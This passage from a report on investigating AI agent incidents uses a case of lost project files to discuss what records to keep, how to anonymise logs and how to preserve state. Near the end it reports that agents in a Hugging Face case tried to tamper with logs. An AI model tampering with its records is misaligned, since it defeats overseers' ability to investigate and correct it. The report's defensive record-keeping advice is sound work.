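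### Proposals for incident records

Ezell and colleagues start with three groups of causes that an investigator might need to tell apart. System causes include the model's training and the code around the model. Contextual causes include an unclear request or a tool that doesn't show its errors. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act, and Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that a model thinks like a person.

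The categories are sensible, but how Gupta's case is classified depends heavily on the evidence used. Someone who believed his blog post would record a cognitive error, because the agent supposedly overlooked a failed mkdir. If the quoting hypothesis is right, the main cause was a fault in the harness, and the agent's failure to check the folder was a secondary cause. Someone entering the case in an incident database could confidently choose either classification. The choice also affects the remedy, since training a model to read error messages wouldn't repair a harness that changes paths.

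To separate such causes, Ezell and colleagues want records of the inputs and outputs of the model and every other component. They also want details of the tools, including each tool's state before, during and after the agent used it. For a file tool, that means the contents of the relevant folders. Developers would include some of this in the incident report, with sensitive material removed, and keep the rest in case investigators asked for it.

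When *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* appeared in 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, so the records might be gone if a user noticed a missing file after two months. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing. Some facts never reach the developer, such as which software the user has installed, so the paper suggests asking users to volunteer them.

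*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to list what a report should contain when someone attacks an agent. Parts of the list would also suit accidents. It distinguishes the tools an agent could use from those it used, and the autonomy its designers intended from the autonomy it had in practice. For Gupta's session, the details about autonomy would include whether he approved each move or had approved them all in advance.

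Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that an incident can come from the interaction of components that each work as expected. The quoting hypothesis describes this kind of fault. Node.js and cmd.exe would each have followed their own rules, so a record of only one of them might show nothing unusual.

They also describe a "semantic gap": a computer may record where a user clicked, but not that the user clicked "approve". The reverse problem is just as serious for files. "Created the project folder" is easy to understand, but it leaves out the folder's path, which was what the whole dispute was about. A report needs both the plain description and the full path.

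Their privacy advice is harder to reconcile with a case like Gupta's. They suggest that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that nobody can identify the people involved, but they allow more detail when a report has to support reproduction. Without that exception, Gupta's case would have been recorded only as data loss after a failed command, and nobody could have discovered the mistake.

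The European Union's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, and companies must keep them for at least six months. But as Pustozerova and colleagues note, the Act doesn't specify what to record about tool calls, and the high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, they probably wouldn't cover an agent tidying a hobbyist's folder. After a small accident, the only records are likely to be what the harness saves by default and what the user thinks to copy.

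Users also need a reason to share their logs. Pustozerova and colleagues cite European aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove names, and protect people who report from punishment. Gupta used his own name and published the evidence that undermined his theory, and a commenter called him incompetent for it, which may lead others to keep their logs private.

### A minimal record for a file incident

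Most file incidents don't need everything on those lists. The table below covers the facts someone would need to replay one and find out what happened to the files.

| Record | What it would have settled for Gupta | What the user can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Each command as the model wrote it, and the line the harness passed to Windows | Whether the harness altered the path | Names, if the replacements keep the spaces and symbols |
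| The full working directory before each command | Where `..` should have led | The account name |
| Each command's exit status, output and duration | Whether mkdir succeeded and how many files moved | Names and any passwords in the output |
| Versions of the harness, shell and Windows | Which software a replay needs | Usually nothing |
| Listings of the source, the intended destination and the top of the drive, before and after | Where the folder went and whether the files survived | Names and unrelated files, but not the number of affected files |
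| The request and the user's approvals | Whether Gupta had agreed to each move | Personal remarks |
| Model version, temperature and seed | Neither dispute. They matter only for asking the model again | Usually nothing |

The listings would have been the most valuable. If one had shown a new "anuraag_xyz project" folder in `C:\` with all of Gupta's files in it, nobody would have needed the blog post's explanation or the argument about the move command. The exit status is weaker evidence. In the `#` bug, Cursor's agent received an exit status of zero for commands that never ran, and one of the few clues was that each took only about 40 milliseconds.

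Hiding names is usually safe if the replacement has the same form as the original. Gupta's move command shows how it can go wrong:

```
Original:            move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"
Safe replacement:    move * "..\aaaaaaa_bbb ccccccc"
Changes the test:    move * ..\project
Prevents a replay:   move * "[redacted]"
```

The name `project` has no space, so the path no longer needs quotation marks, and a replay would not reproduce a fault in handling them. Replacing the whole path also hides the two dots, which were the reason to suspect a wrong location. The `#` bug shows the problem even more clearly, because a user who tidied up the project folder's name before reporting the bug would have removed the cause from the report.

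Each name replaced in a log needs the same replacement everywhere, and different names must stay different. Otherwise a replay could create a collision between files that never shared a name, or remove a collision that did happen. It's also best to keep the drive letter, the number of folders in the path, the file extensions and the approximate path length, which matters because Windows programs can fail on very long paths.

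A move command works the same way whatever the files contain, so a tester can use dummy files. The user can record a *hash* of each file, a short code calculated from its contents, to check whether files found later are the missing ones. With hashes from before the session, Gupta could have confirmed that the files in `C:\` were complete and unaltered. It is safer to keep hashes of short or predictable files private, because someone who guesses the contents can use the hash to confirm the guess.

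The agent should not be able to change the record. According to Greenblatt, agents in the Hugging Face case tried to tamper with logs. Nothing suggests that Gupta's agent did this, but an agent that can accidentally delete a project can also delete a log stored inside it. In the thread on frontpage, ryankrage77 proposed saving a copy of the files after each step in a place the agent can't access and has no information about. These copies would serve the same purpose as the listings and also let the user recover the files.

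Another commenter, tolerance, would have run the whole experiment in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one. Its owner can save its complete state and return to it later. A state saved just before Gupta's request would have preserved the folders, the shell and the installed version of Gemini CLI, so a tester could have run the same commands repeatedly from the same starting point.
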